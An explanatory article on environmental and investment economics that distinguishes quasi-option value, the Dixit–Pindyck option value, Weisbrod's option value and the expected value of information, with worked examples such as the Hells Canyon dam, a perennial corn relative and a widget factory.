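# Quasi-option value, Dixit–Pindyck option value and risk aversion: how they differ and how they are confused

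## Irreversible choices and the three meanings of "option value"

Economists use "option value" for three different quantities, all of which concern the worth of keeping a choice open. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from learning something while an irreversible step is delayed. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, which writers on finance call real option value, is the net gain from being free to act later rather than having to act now or never. The oldest, which goes back to Burton Weisbrod, is the amount people facing a risk would pay in advance to keep a good available, beyond the benefit they can expect from it. The three often come up in the same decision about a river or forest, but they can differ in size, so substituting a figure for one for another can make the calculation wrong.

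### A dam, now or never

Cost-benefit analysis is the usual tool for deciding whether to dam a valley. An analyst puts a money value on what people gain and lose from the project and compares the totals. The dam would yield electricity year after year. The valley, left alone, yields fishing, hunting, scenery and perhaps things that nobody has yet found there. Most of these amounts are uncertain, so the analyst uses expected values, multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results. A valley that will prove to be worth 10 million with probability 0.3 and 1 million with probability 0.7 has an expected value of 3.7 million. The analyst usually discounts later amounts by some percentage a year, and the discounted total is a present value. The net present value (NPV) of the dam is then the expected value of building it now minus the expected value of never building it.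 The standard rule is to build if the NPV is positive.

That rule treats the choice as now or never. According to the OECD chapter *Quasi-option value*, most cost-benefit studies do the same, comparing immediate development with permanent preservation and leaving out the possibility of preserving for a while and deciding later.

For example, around 1970 the US Federal Power Commission was holding hearings on a proposed hydroelectric project in Hells Canyon on the Snake River. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, used the traditional method to estimate the dam's benefit at 2.9 million dollars a year. They valued the fishing and hunting that people would lose at about 0.9 million dollars in the first year, nearly half of it from 84,000 days of angling at 5 dollars a day. On these figures, the dam's annual benefit is about three times the first-year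 loss.

The three economists then let the benefits of both the dam and the untouched canyon change over time. A dam's benefit is only the saving over the next cheapest source of power, and that saving shrinks as newer, more efficient plants come in. Demand for wilderness was growing. With a discount rate of 9 per cent, and if visits at first grew by 10 per cent a year and what people would pay for them by 5 per cent, the canyon needed to yield only about 80,000 dollars in its first year to match the dam over the long run. Its measured first-year benefits were about eleven times that.

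This calculation includes no option value. Fisher and colleagues used expected benefits and assumed risk neutrality. They noted that a decision against building could be revised at any time if conditions changed, while a decision to build could not, but they did not put a figure on the difference. Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining with Environmental Risk*, trace the idea of quasi-option value partly to the Snake River proposal, and say the ordinary analysis favoured the dam because it left out the cost of giving up flexibility. In the 1972 paper, however, the dam already has the lower expected value once the growth rates are included. The canyon is therefore a good example of an irreversible choice, but a weaker example of a choice that option value would have changed.

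### Irreversibility, learning and risk aversion

An irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo later. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) strictly defines a position as perfectly irreversible when nothing the decision-maker does afterwards can change the course of events. Few real cases fully meet that definition. A felled forest may grow back as a different forest, and mining companies have replanted some old coal workings, but restoration cannot bring back an extinct species or a flooded canyon. Spending can also be irreversible. A fishing fleet has little use except fishing, so if the fish disappear, the owners cannot recover what they spent on the boats.

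Irreversibility alone gives no reason to wait. If the decision-maker will know no more next year than today, and the costs and benefits don't change, delay only postpones the project's results. Learning gives a reason to wait if the information arrives in time to change the later choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use the example of a wild relative of maize that botanists found in a remote mountain range in Mexico. The plant comes up every year without replanting and is immune to several major virus diseases. Breeders might get a cheaper crop out of it, or nothing. Research would settle which, whereas clearing the land would destroy the plant without answering the question. This is independent learning, in which the information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. In dependent learning, at least some of the information can be obtained only by taking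 that step.

A small example shows how learning can make it worthwhile to wait. In *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, a law article on offshore oil leases, Livermore imagines two friends planning a weekend lemonade stand. The materials cost 45 dollars, and the stand takes a day to set up. On Friday they know that Saturday will be sunny, which makes a sunny Sunday 75 per cent likely. If they commit on Friday, they take in 7.50 on Saturday and then 50 on Sunday if it is sunny or 10 if it is not, for an expected profit of 2.50. The NPV is positive, so by the standard rule they should go ahead. If they wait until Saturday, when they will know Sunday's weather for certain, they give up Saturday's 7.50 but buy the materials only if Sunday will be sunny. They then have a 75 per cent chance of making 5 dollars and otherwise make nothing. Their expected profit is 3.75, so waiting is better even though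 committing on Friday has a positive NPV.

That calculation does not depend on the friends disliking risk. Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. In Livermore's example, a risk-averse person prefers 10 dollars in hand to an even chance of 20. The risk premium is the expected value that person would give up to avoid the risk. Someone who would accept no less than 8 dollars in place of the gamble has a risk premium of 2. A risk-neutral person looks only at expected values and has no risk premium, but would still wait until Saturday to set up the stand, because 3.75 is more than 2.50. Dislike of risk and the prospect of information are therefore separate reasons for caution, and a decision-maker can have either without the other.

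### Where the three terms came from

Weisbrod argued in 1964 that a park has value to people who expect to visit it someday but never do. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that when development is irreversible and better information will arrive later, preservation has a value that a now-or-never comparison leaves out. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* popularized a theory from finance in which a firm's opportunity to invest resembles a stock option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

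Costello and Kolstad explain that Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their idea from Weisbrod's. Later research supported the distinction, and Graham-Tomasi reports that Weisbrod's value derives from risk aversion, whereas Arrow and Fisher had derived theirs for a risk-neutral decision-maker. But confusion over the terms continued. In 1989 a US federal appeals court, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, classed Weisbrod's option value among the values that people place on nature they never use. Livermore calls this a mistake, because the value depends on the possibility of visiting, and he lists an earlier book he co-wrote among the works that confused the concepts.

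Even the OECD chapter, a careful guide, uses "quasi-option value" in two senses. It first defines the term as the value of the information that delay brings. By the end of its worked example, it uses the term for the expected value of waiting minus the value of developing at once or of preserving for good, whichever is larger. When waiting is the best choice, this is exactly the Dixit–Pindyck quantity. Formulas therefore distinguish the concepts more reliably than names do, and for a risk-neutral decision-maker they can all be written using only four numbers.

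### A running example

Suppose a developer has a new technology ready for release, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Releasing it now brings an immediate benefit of 20, followed in the next period by a gain of 100 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 400 with probability 0.1. Waiting brings 0 now and leaves the developer free to release the technology in the second period, with the same second-period outcomes and probabilities. By then the developer may have learned whether the technology leads to the gain or the loss, and releasing it early does not affect whether they learn this. The units are arbitrary, there is no discounting, and for now only expected value matters.

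The set-up follows the two-period model that Traeger (2013) uses in *What's the Option?* to distinguish the option values. Four expected values matter in his model, and a letter denotes each.

**A** is the value of acting now. The developer collects the 20 and then takes whatever comes:

A = 20 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 20 + 90 − 40 = 70.

**N** is the value of never acting. The technology stays on the shelf in both periods, so N = 0.

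**P** is the value of waiting when the developer can still act later but learns nothing in the meantime. The odds are the same in the second period, so release has an expected value of 90 − 40 = 50 and holding back has a value of 0. The developer does better to release, so P = 50.

**L** is the value of waiting, learning the truth and then deciding. Nine times in ten the news is good and the developer releases for 100. One time in ten the news is bad and the technology stays where it is, at 0:

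L = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

P and L differ only in the order of two operations. Write $u_1(0)$ for what holding back yields in the first period, $x$ for the second-period choice (0 to hold back, 1 to release), $\theta$ for the unknown truth and $u_2(0,x,\theta)$ for what that choice yields in the second period after a first period of waiting. Then

$$P = u_1(0) + \max_x E[u_2(0,x,\theta)], \qquad L = u_1(0) + E[\max_x u_2(0,x,\theta)].$$

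For P, the developer averages over the possible truths and then picks one action for all of them, while for L, the developer picks the best action for each possible truth and then averages. L is never below P, because a developer who learns the truth can ignore it, and P is never below N, because a developer who may release later can choose not to. A has no fixed place in this order. As Traeger points out, A is also the same with or without learning, since after a release there is no choice left for the information to improve.

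In a now-or-never comparison, releasing is worth 70 and not releasing is worth 0, so the developer releases. If the developer can wait but will learn nothing by doing so, waiting is worth 50, because it gives up the first-period 20, and the developer still releases. If the developer will learn the truth before having to decide, waiting is worth 90 and becomes the better choice. It still gives up the 20, but it now avoids a one-in-ten chance of losing 400, a gain of 40.

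Irreversibility matters just as much. If the developer could recall the technology at the start of the second period, before any harm, releasing at once would bring 20, plus 100 in the good case and 0 in the bad one. The expected value would be 110, which is higher than that of waiting, with or without news.

The four letters are enough to define every notion in the table below except Weisbrod's. His depends on the preferences of the person at risk, so two people facing the same odds can have different option values. The OECD chapter defines it using the option price and the expected consumer surplus. The option price is the most a person would pay, before knowing how things will turn out, to keep the good available. The consumer surplus is what the good is worth to that person beyond the price of using it, once things have turned out.

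Traeger also defines a simple option value, which is the gain from being free to act later when no new information will arrive. Fisher and Hanemann compare quasi-option value with the expected value of information, an older concept from decision theory. The expected value of information assumes that the decision-maker makes the best first choice with learning and the best first choice without it, which may differ.

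| Notion | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | A − N | How much better is acting now than never acting? |
| Quasi-option value (QOV) | L − P | If the irreversible act waits, how much is it worth to learn before deciding? |
| Simple option value (SOV) | P − N | If the act waits and no news will come, how much is it worth to be free to act later? |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV) | max(A, L) − max(A, N) | How much better off is someone who may act now or later than someone who must act now or never? |
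| Expected value of information (EVI) | max(A, L) − max(A, P) | How much does the prospect of learning add when the first choice, too, is the best available in each case? |
| Weisbrod's option value | option price − expected consumer surplus | How much more than the expected benefit would a person pay in advance to keep a good available? |

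## Quasi-option value as a conditional value of information

Quasi-option value is L − P, the gain from learning while postponing the irreversible act. In the running example it is 90 − 50 = 40. This form of the formula comes from the economist Michael Hanemann, who simplified the 1974 work of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry. Hanemann (1983) presented a version of the argument at the annual meeting of the American Agricultural Economics Association, and a journal published it six years later.

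### Why the value cannot be negative

Hanemann's planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the shares developed in the first and second periods. Development is irreversible, so neither share can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 1. The first period's net benefit, $B_1(d_1)$, is certain. The second period's, $B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)$, depends on the total developed by then and on an unknown state of the world, $\theta$. Both include the benefits of the land left wild. Benefits are linear in the amount developed, so in each period the planner does best by developing either all the remaining land or none of it. The planner may or may not learn $\theta$ before the second period, and developing early does not affect whether this happens.

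The value of a first-period choice is then

$$V^*(d_1) = B_1(d_1) + \max_{d_2} E[B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)]$$

if no news will come, and

$$\hat V(d_1) = B_1(d_1) + E[\max_{d_2} B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)]$$

if the truth will be known. In the letters of the running example, $V^*(0)$ is P and $\hat V(0)$ is L. Both $V^*(1)$ and $\hat V(1)$ equal A. Subtracting P from L removes the first-period benefit and leaves

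$$\text{QOV} = E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}] - \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}.$$

This is the average value of choosing the best action for each possible truth, minus the highest average value of any single action. It can't be negative, because the best action for each truth is at least as good as the action the planner would choose without news, so choosing it each time is at least as good on average. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, the average of $f(X)$ is at least $f$ of the average of $X$ for any convex function $f$ (one whose graph never bends downwards). The function max(0, $x$) is convex. In the running example, the average of max(0, 100) and max(0, −400), with weights 0.9 and 0.1, is 90, whereas max(0, 50) is 50.

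The value is zero when no possible news would change the choice, even if the developer is uncertain about the outcome. If the bad outcome were a gain of 10 instead of a loss of 400, the developer would release in either case, and L and P would both be 91.

For the original payoffs, quasi-option value rises with the probability of the bad outcome until that probability reaches 0.2, then falls. At a probability of 0.1, an uninformed developer would release in the second period, so the news is useful because it prevents a loss of 400 one time in ten. At 0.3, an uninformed developer would hold back, so the news is useful because it allows a gain of 100 seven times in ten, and quasi-option value is 70. The peak is 80, at a probability of 0.2, where the uninformed developer is indifferent between the two actions. Above 0.2, the value falls because the news becomes less likely to change the developer's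 decision to hold back.

Most real news is inconclusive. Suppose that a test raises an alarm in 80 per cent of the bad cases and 10 per cent of the good ones. The developer does better to hold back after an alarm and release otherwise, so L becomes 0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 400 = 73. Quasi-option value drops from 40 to 23, but waiting is still slightly better than releasing now, which yields 70. A test that raises an alarm in only 40 per cent of the bad cases and in 20 per cent of the good ones has no value, because release has a positive expected value even after an alarm. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, used a more general model to prove that a more informative experiment cannot lower the value of the planner's problem.

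Fisher and Hanemann point out that the inequality holds whether the benefits in the formula are amounts of money or utility. A risk-averse planner would calculate in utility and might get a different figure, but that figure could not be negative either.

### The shadow tax on development

Arrow and Fisher presented quasi-option value as a correction to a mistake. Their planner replaces uncertain future amounts with expected values and overlooks the fact that better information will arrive. As a result, the planner compares A with P when they should compare A with L. In the running example, the planner compares 70 with 50 and releases the technology.

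A tax on acting now can put this right without making the planner think about information at all. If T is the tax, the planner will compare P with A − T. The difference between them should equal the true difference between waiting and acting:

$$P - (A - T) = L - A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = L - P.$$

The tax is quasi-option value. A charge of 40 lowers the value of release from 70 to 30, while waiting is worth 50, so the planner waits. The margin of 20 is the same as that between 90 and 70. Economists call this a shadow tax because it is only an entry in the planner's calculation and nobody has to pay it. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, obtain the same number as a subsidy to preservation, which raises the value of waiting from 50 to 90 and leaves release at 70.

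The correction is the right size for a planner who already counts P, which includes the value of being free to act later. A planner who compares acting now with never acting has left out the value of that freedom as well as the value of information.

When the uninformed planner expects to develop in the second period anyway, the expected second-period benefits are the same whether development starts now or later, so they cancel. The decision then depends only on whether the immediate benefit of developing now exceeds quasi-option value. In the running example, the immediate benefit is 20 and quasi-option value is 40, so waiting is better. An immediate benefit above 40 would reverse the decision.

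The tax can also be large without changing the developer's decision. If the bad outcome has a probability of 0.3, releasing now is worth −30 and waiting without news is worth 0. The uninformed developer already waits, so a tax of 70 only increases the advantage of waiting.

### Freeman's negative values

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, argued that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives independently of development. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, which circulated in 1985 and was published in a journal in 1987. They use a model close to Freeman's, with two possible states of the world.

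Developing the whole tract yields $B_1$ in the first period. In the second it yields $\beta$, a gain, with probability $p$, or $\alpha$, a loss and so a negative number, with probability $1-p$. Land left wild yields 0. The running example is this model with $B_1 = 20$, $p = 0.9$, $\beta = 100$ and $\alpha = -400$. The expected values are

$$A = B_1 + p\beta + (1-p)\alpha, \qquad L = p\beta, \qquad P = \max\{0,\; p\beta + (1-p)\alpha\}.$$

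Two differences matter here. The net benefit of preservation is what the planner gains by waiting for the news instead of developing now:

$$L - A = -B_1 - (1-p)\alpha.$$

Quasi-option value is

$$L - P = \begin{cases} -(1-p)\alpha & \text{if } p\beta + (1-p)\alpha > 0,\\ p\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because $\alpha$ is negative, quasi-option value is positive on both lines. The net benefit of preservation can have either sign, because a large enough $B_1$ outweighs the loss that waiting avoids. Fisher and Hanemann trace the disagreement to one definition in Freeman's paper, which subtracts A from L, whereas Arrow and Fisher's concept subtracts P.

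Suppose the immediate benefit in the running example is 60 instead of 20. Releasing now is worth 110. Waiting for the news is still worth 90, and waiting without it 50. The net benefit of preservation is therefore −20, while quasi-option value is still 40. If someone reports a negative "quasi-option value" for this case, the calculation and the decision it supports may both be correct, but theult is a different quantity. It can't serve as the tax, because an adjustment of −20 would make the uninformed planner value release at 130.

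So a positive quasi-option value does not mean that the planner should wait. Fisher and Hanemann insist on this, and they quote Arrow and Fisher to show that the original paper never claimed otherwise. In that paper, irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting, and the planner then weighs benefits against costs as usual. The sign does determine the direction of any error from ignoring independent information. The planner may undervalue preservation but can't overvalue it, since P − A can't exceed L − A. A planner who undervalues it may still reach the right decision, as happens when the immediate benefit is 60.

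Freeman's critics accepted his further point that quasi-option value is the product of a properly structured decision analysis and can't be estimated separately as an input to one. This follows from the formula, because anyone who has calculated L and P needs only A to know what to do, and no longer needs the tax. Freeman's paper also considered information that only development can supply. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the conclusions for independent learning don't apply in that case.

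### What "conditional" means

L and P are both values of waiting, so quasi-option value is a conditional value of information. It is what the news is worth given that the planner does not take the irreversible action now. The expected value of information, max(A, L) − max(A, P), is not conditional on waiting.

Jon Conrad suggested in 1980 that quasi-option value and the value of information were the same. Whether they are equal depends on what the planner would do in each setting. The running example covers the possibilities if only the immediate benefit of release varies, with P fixed at 50 and L at 90.

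| Immediate benefit | A | Best choice without news | Best choice with news | EVI | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 40 | wait (50) | wait (90) | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 70 | release (70) | wait (90) | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 110 | release (110) | release (110) | 0 | 40 |

If early release costs 10, the developer waits with or without news, and the condition makes no difference. If it brings 20, the developer releases early without news but waits when news is coming. The developer then gets 90 instead of 70, so the gain is 20 rather than the 40 measured against waiting uninformed, which yields only 50. If early release brings 60, the developer releases early in both settings and never uses the news, so the expected value of the news is zero. Quasi-option value is 40 in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the immediate benefit. The remaining combination, waiting without news but releasing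 early when news is coming, cannot occur because news never makes waiting less attractive.

Quasi-option value is therefore never smaller than the expected value of information. Neither term of the expected value of information can fall below A. Where this floor binds, it raises the smaller term by at least as much as the larger one, so it can only narrow the gap between them.

Option value is greater than or equal to the unconditional value of information. Fisher and Krutilla, who take the result from Hanemann's working paper, state this explicitly, as do Fisher and Hanemann. The abstract of Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) is easy to misread on this point. It calls option value "distinct from but bounded by the value of information in the overall decision problem". The value of information is the lower bound here, although "bounded by" usually suggests an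 upper one.

In Conrad's numerical example, the two figures agreed. Graham-Tomasi explains that Conrad implicitly assumed waiting was the best choice both with and without learning. His example therefore belongs in the top row of the table, the only row in which the two figures must be equal.

The difference matters when somebody has to pay for the research. Suppose the study that would reveal the truth in the running example costs 30. The developer should not buy it, even though it costs less than the quasi-option value of 40, because waiting and paying for it leaves 60, while releasing at once brings 70. The most the developer should pay is 20, the expected value of information. Fisher and Hanemann, in their reply to Freeman, use this unconditional figure as the limit on what information is worth buying. Quasi-option value would be the right limit only for someone who had already decided,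 or was obliged, to wait.

The same condition appears in a survey question that Fisher and Hanemann later suggested for contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as an unspoiled valley. The question asks how much a planner who does not develop now would pay for information, arriving in time for the later choice, about future benefits. The developer in the running example should answer 40. Without the assumption that the planner does not develop now, the right answer is 20. A planner who overlooked that assumption would therefore answer 20, and the survey would wrongly record this as an option value.

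They add that the most a planner would pay for the information can differ from the least the planner would accept to go without it, if extra income is not a perfect substitute for the information or for the land. This difference does not appear in the 40 from the running example because every outcome there is already in the same units.

### The perennial corn example

Fisher and Hanemann also apply the formula to their wild relative of maize from the Mexican mountains, in an exercise they describe as partly realistic and partly hypothetical. They ask how much it would be worth to learn, before deciding what to do with the tract where the plant grows, whether breeders can get a cheaper crop from the plant.

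The market is the realistic part of the example. With quantities in billions of bushels a year and the price $p$ in dollars per bushel, American demand for corn is 23.7 − 8.6$p$ and supply is −420 + 213.2$p$. Fisher and Hanemann simplified these curves from published estimates. The curves cross at a price of about 2 dollars and sales of about 6.5 billion bushels, and growers start producing at 1.97 dollars. A perennial variety would lower that starting price. The benefit would be the combined gain to consumers and growers, which is the area between the old and new supply curves.

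The size of the shift in the supply curve is an assumption. In the best case, the starting price falls to 1.25 dollars, which makes preservation worth 6.82 billion dollars a year. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 per cent chance that preservation yields any benefit, and they treat every position of the supply curve between the best and worst cases as equally likely.

The figures for development rest on even less evidence. The benefit of development can be anything from a loss of about 0.78 billion to a gain of 7 billion, again with all values equally likely, so the chance of a gain is 90 per cent. Fisher and Hanemann chose 7 billion to match the order of magnitude of preservation's best case, and did not estimate what developing a remote mountain tract would yield.

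With these inputs, the expected future benefit is 3.111 billion dollars for development and 0.763 billion for preservation. The option value is 0.328 billion. All three are undiscounted annual amounts.

An uninformed planner would develop in the second period, because 3.111 is far more than 0.763. The short rule therefore applies, and the decision depends only on current benefits and the option value. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop now if the current benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by any amount, while one who took account of it would do so only if the difference were more than 0.328 billion. Fisher and Hanemann give no figures for current benefits, so the example provides a threshold but doesn't show whether the planner should develop now.

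The news is worth 0.328 billion, even though development is ahead by more than 2.3 billion on average, because the possible values of the two benefits overlap considerably. If the benefits are independent, the assumed ranges imply that preservation turns out to be the better use in about one case in five, by about 1.65 billion on average in those cases. Multiplying that probability by that average gives the 0.328 billion. Most of it comes from cases in which the breeders succeed. The rest, roughly 0.03 billion, is unrelated to corn and comes from cases in which the breeders fail but development would have lost money anyway.

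The result is sensitive to the invented inputs. If the chance of a useful variety is 5 per cent instead of 25, with everything else the same, the option value falls to about 0.1 billion. By the time Fisher and Hanemann wrote, botanists had already found the plant, so part of the uncertainty in the model had gone. Fisher and Hanemann admit to some "cheating" here and suggest reading the figure as the option value in 1976, a year before the discovery, when nobody knew that the tract held anything useful. A real study would have required a survey of the area to estimate the chances.

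A few years earlier, Fisher and Krutilla had made a much simpler calculation for the same plant. They multiplied the cost of seed and ground preparation, about 150 dollars a hectare, by the 28 million hectares of American corn and estimated savings of around 4 billion dollars a year. They called the figure highly conjectural and noted that a perennial might yield less and need more pesticide. Even if the figure were exact, it would measure the benefit of success, not the option value. To calculate the option value, an analyst also needs the probability of success, the value of the alternative use, and the chance that the information would change the decision.

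### When part of the tract can be developed

Hanemann warns in the abstract that some of the conclusions need modification when the planner can choose any level of development between none and all. By Jensen's inequality, the value of information is still zero or more for any given amount of first-period development. However, only an all-or-nothing choice guarantees that this value equals the shadow tax and that the prospect of learning never leads to more development now.

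Suppose that a planner can develop up to 100 hectares, and that each extra hectare is worth less than the one before. After $d$ hectares, the next one brings a benefit of 55 − $d$ thousand dollars in the first period. In the second period it brings either 100 − $d$ or 10 − $d$ thousand, with equal probability. A planner who expects no news about which it will be develops 55 hectares now. A planner who expects to learn which it will be before the second period develops only 40 now. After 40 hectares, one more brings 15 thousand dollars now but has a one-half chance of costing 30 thousand later, if the news is bad. If the news is good, the planner can develop the other 60 hectares then.

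The tax that leads the uninformed planner to stop at 40 hectares is therefore 15 thousand dollars per hectare. Quasi-option value in Hanemann's sense, the value of the news if the planner develops nothing in the first period, is about 1.01 million dollars for the whole tract. Dividing this by 100 hectares gives a tax of about 10 thousand dollars per hectare, and the planner would stop at 45 hectares, five too many. The tax has to measure the expected regret over the last hectare, while quasi-option value is a total for the tract. In the all-or-nothing model, every hectare has the same expected regret and the size of the tract is 1, so the tax rate and the total are equal.

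In 1985, Graham-Tomasi proposed calling the rate a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the total. But in his 1993 survey, he used "quasi-option value" for the tax. A published quasi-option value for a choice of degree may therefore be either the rate or the total.

The prospect of learning can also favour more development. Suppose the planner can develop none, half or all of a tract, and good and bad news are equally likely. In the second period, full development brings 100 if the news is good and −400 if it is bad. A half-developed tract brings −20 in either case, perhaps because it is too small for a profitable project and too broken up for the wildlife. An untouched tract brings 0. Developing half or all of the tract now brings 15 in the first period.

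Without news, the planner would not proceed to full development in the second period, since its expected value is −150. Starting with half the tract is then worth 15 − 20 = −5, so the planner does better to develop nothing. With news, starting from nothing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Starting with half is worth 15 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 55, because the planner can finish the project if the news is good and is left with a half-developed tract only if it is bad. Full development at once is worth −135 with or without news. A planner who expects news therefore does best to develop half the tract at once, even though this step is irreversible.

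Information is worth 50 when the tract is untouched and 60 when it is half-developed. Because it is worth more after the irreversible step than before it, the correction for the uninformed planner is a subsidy of 10 to partial development, which is a negative tax. Cases like this are behind the statement in Graham-Tomasi's survey that quasi-option value, in the sense of a tax, can have either sign unless the model is restricted further. This example doesn't make Freeman's claim right, because that claim concerned an all-or-nothing choice.

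One such restriction is that benefits are concave, meaning each further hectare adds less than the last, as in the 100-hectare example. Fisher and Hanemann note that other economists had found the same qualitative results with concave benefits, and Graham-Tomasi proves that in a model of this kind a planner who expects to learn develops no more in the first period than one who doesn't. Benefits in the half-developed tract example aren't concave because, in the good case, developing the first half brings a loss and developing the second a large gain.

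Fisher and Krutilla offer another approach, dividing the land into subareas. If the benefits of developing each subarea are proportional to the amount developed and do not depend on what happens to the others, the all-or-nothing result applies to each subarea separately, and a planner who expects to learn develops a smaller fraction of the whole. They thought the division plausible, especially for a large and varied area, but were less confident that the benefits of one subarea would be independent of the rest.

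## The Dixit–Pindyck option value and why it is a different number

Quasi-option value compares two ways of waiting, one with news and one without. A developer who has to decide whether to act today needs a different comparison, between waiting and acting. The Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV) supplies it. It is the best the developer can do when free to act now or later, minus the best the developer can do when the choice is now or never:

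$$\text{DPOV} = \max(A, L) - \max(A, N).$$

In the running example, the Dixit–Pindyck option value is 90 − 70 = 20, half the quasi-option value of 40. Releasing at once is the better of the two now-or-never choices, so the developer gains 20 by waiting for the news instead of releasing.

### The widget factory

Dixit and Pindyck illustrate their option value with a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. The factory costs 1,600 dollars, and the firm can't get the money back. A widget sells for 200 dollars this year. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal odds, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent, so an income of 200 a year that starts next year is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today.

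If the firm builds now, it pays 1,600, sells one widget for 200 and can expect an average price of 200 from then on:

A = −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600.

If it never builds, N = 0. If it waits a year but has to commit without seeing the new price, the average price is still 200, so it expects the same gain of 600 one year later:

P = 600/1.1 = 545.

If it sees the new price before deciding, it builds only when the price is 300. The factory is then worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300 in that year. At a price of 100 it would be worth 1,100, which doesn't cover the cost. So

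L = 0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600)/1.1 = 773.

The Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173 dollars. Quasi-option value is L − P, which is 227 dollars when rounded only at the end. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), which expresses both values in terms of financial options, gives the same two figures.

The 55-dollar gap between them is what the firm loses by delaying a profitable project for a year without learning anything. L and P both include this loss, so it cancels out of quasi-option value, but it remains in the Dixit–Pindyck value because A involves no delay.

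Suppose the owner of the only suitable site will reserve it for a year for 200 dollars. A firm that compared this fee with the quasi-option value of 227 would accept. But paying the fee and waiting leaves the firm with 573, less than the 600 it would get from building now. The firm should pay at most 173 for the right to wait.

### Changing the early benefit

Quasi-option value is larger in both examples so far, but it isn't always. The next table returns to the running example and changes only the immediate benefit of release, keeping P at 50, L at 90 and N at 0.

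| Immediate benefit | A | QOV | DPOV | EVI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 | wait |
| 20 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 20 | wait |
| 45 | 95 | 40 | 0 | 0 | release |

When early release costs 10, the Dixit–Pindyck value is higher than quasi-option value because waiting saves the 10 whether or not the developer learns anything. Even without news, being free to act later would be worth max(40, 50) − max(40, 0) = 10. The news adds another 40.

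When early release brings 45, releasing now is worth 95 in total and waiting for the news is worth 90, so the developer should release the technology now. Quasi-option value is still 40, but the Dixit–Pindyck value has dropped to zero.

A positive Dixit–Pindyck value therefore implies that waiting is best, whereas a positive quasi-option value does not, as the case of 45 shows. If acting now is at least as good as waiting for news, A is at least as large as L, so max(A, L) is A. Since A can't exceed max(A, N), the Dixit–Pindyck value is then zero. It can be positive only if L is larger than A.

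It doesn't follow that a positive Dixit–Pindyck value is evidence that there is something to learn. The 10 that the developer saves by waiting would count towards it in a world with no uncertainty at all. The value splits neatly into these two sources:

$$\text{DPOV} = [\max(A,P) - \max(A,N)] + \text{EVI}.$$

The bracket is the gain from being able to delay when no news will come, and the expected value of information is the additional gain from the news. Neither can be negative. At −10, the bracket is 10 and the expected value of information is 40. At 20, they are 0 and 20, and at 45 both are zero.

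### Fisher's claim that the two are the same

Anthony Fisher, who had introduced quasi-option value with Kenneth Arrow, later came to think that Dixit and Pindyck had derived the same quantity in a different way. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, offered a short proof, and a journal published a version in 2000. His motive was partly practical, since equivalence would give environmental economists what he called a "license" to use the much larger body of results in Dixit and Pindyck's book.

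Fisher's proof starts from the Dixit–Pindyck definition and replaces the factory's profits with the benefits of a dam or a wild valley. The definition requires N, the value of never acting, which is zero for the factory. Fisher pointed out that a valley without a dam yields benefits of its own, which is a fair reason to let N differ from zero. But he also reasoned that a planner who declines to build today may still build tomorrow, so he replaced N with P, the value of waiting without news. The baseline is then no longer a now-or-never choice, and the difference becomes max(A, L) − max(A, P), which is the expected value of information.

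He then subtracted one maximum from the other and cancelled the terms that appear in both, including the whole of A. This leaves L − P, the quasi-option value. But a term inside a maximum can't be cancelled this way. In the running example, max(70, 90) − max(70, 50) is 90 − 70 = 20, whereas cancelling the 70s gives 90 − 50 = 40. Cancelling A gives the right answer only when A is the smaller term in both maxima and so affects neither.

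Which step changes the figure depends on the immediate benefit. When the benefit is −10, changing the baseline lowers the figure from 50 to 40, and the cancellation has no effect. When it is 20, only the cancellation matters, and it raises the figure from 20 to 40.

Fisher also argued that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because the decision-maker can postpone. The second claim holds in this model. The first holds for the factory, where a delay without news would cost the firm 55 dollars, so nobody would choose it. But it fails when early release costs 10, because postponing is then worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing.

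### The pure postponement value

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected the proof and offered a formula for the difference. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what a developer gains by delaying the act without learning anything:

$$\text{DPOV} = (L - P) + (P - A).$$

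For the factory, the pure postponement value is 545 − 600 = −55, and adding it to 227 gives 173, allowing for rounding. In the running example, the pure postponement value is 50 − 70 = −20, or 50 − 40 = 10 if the immediate benefit is −10.

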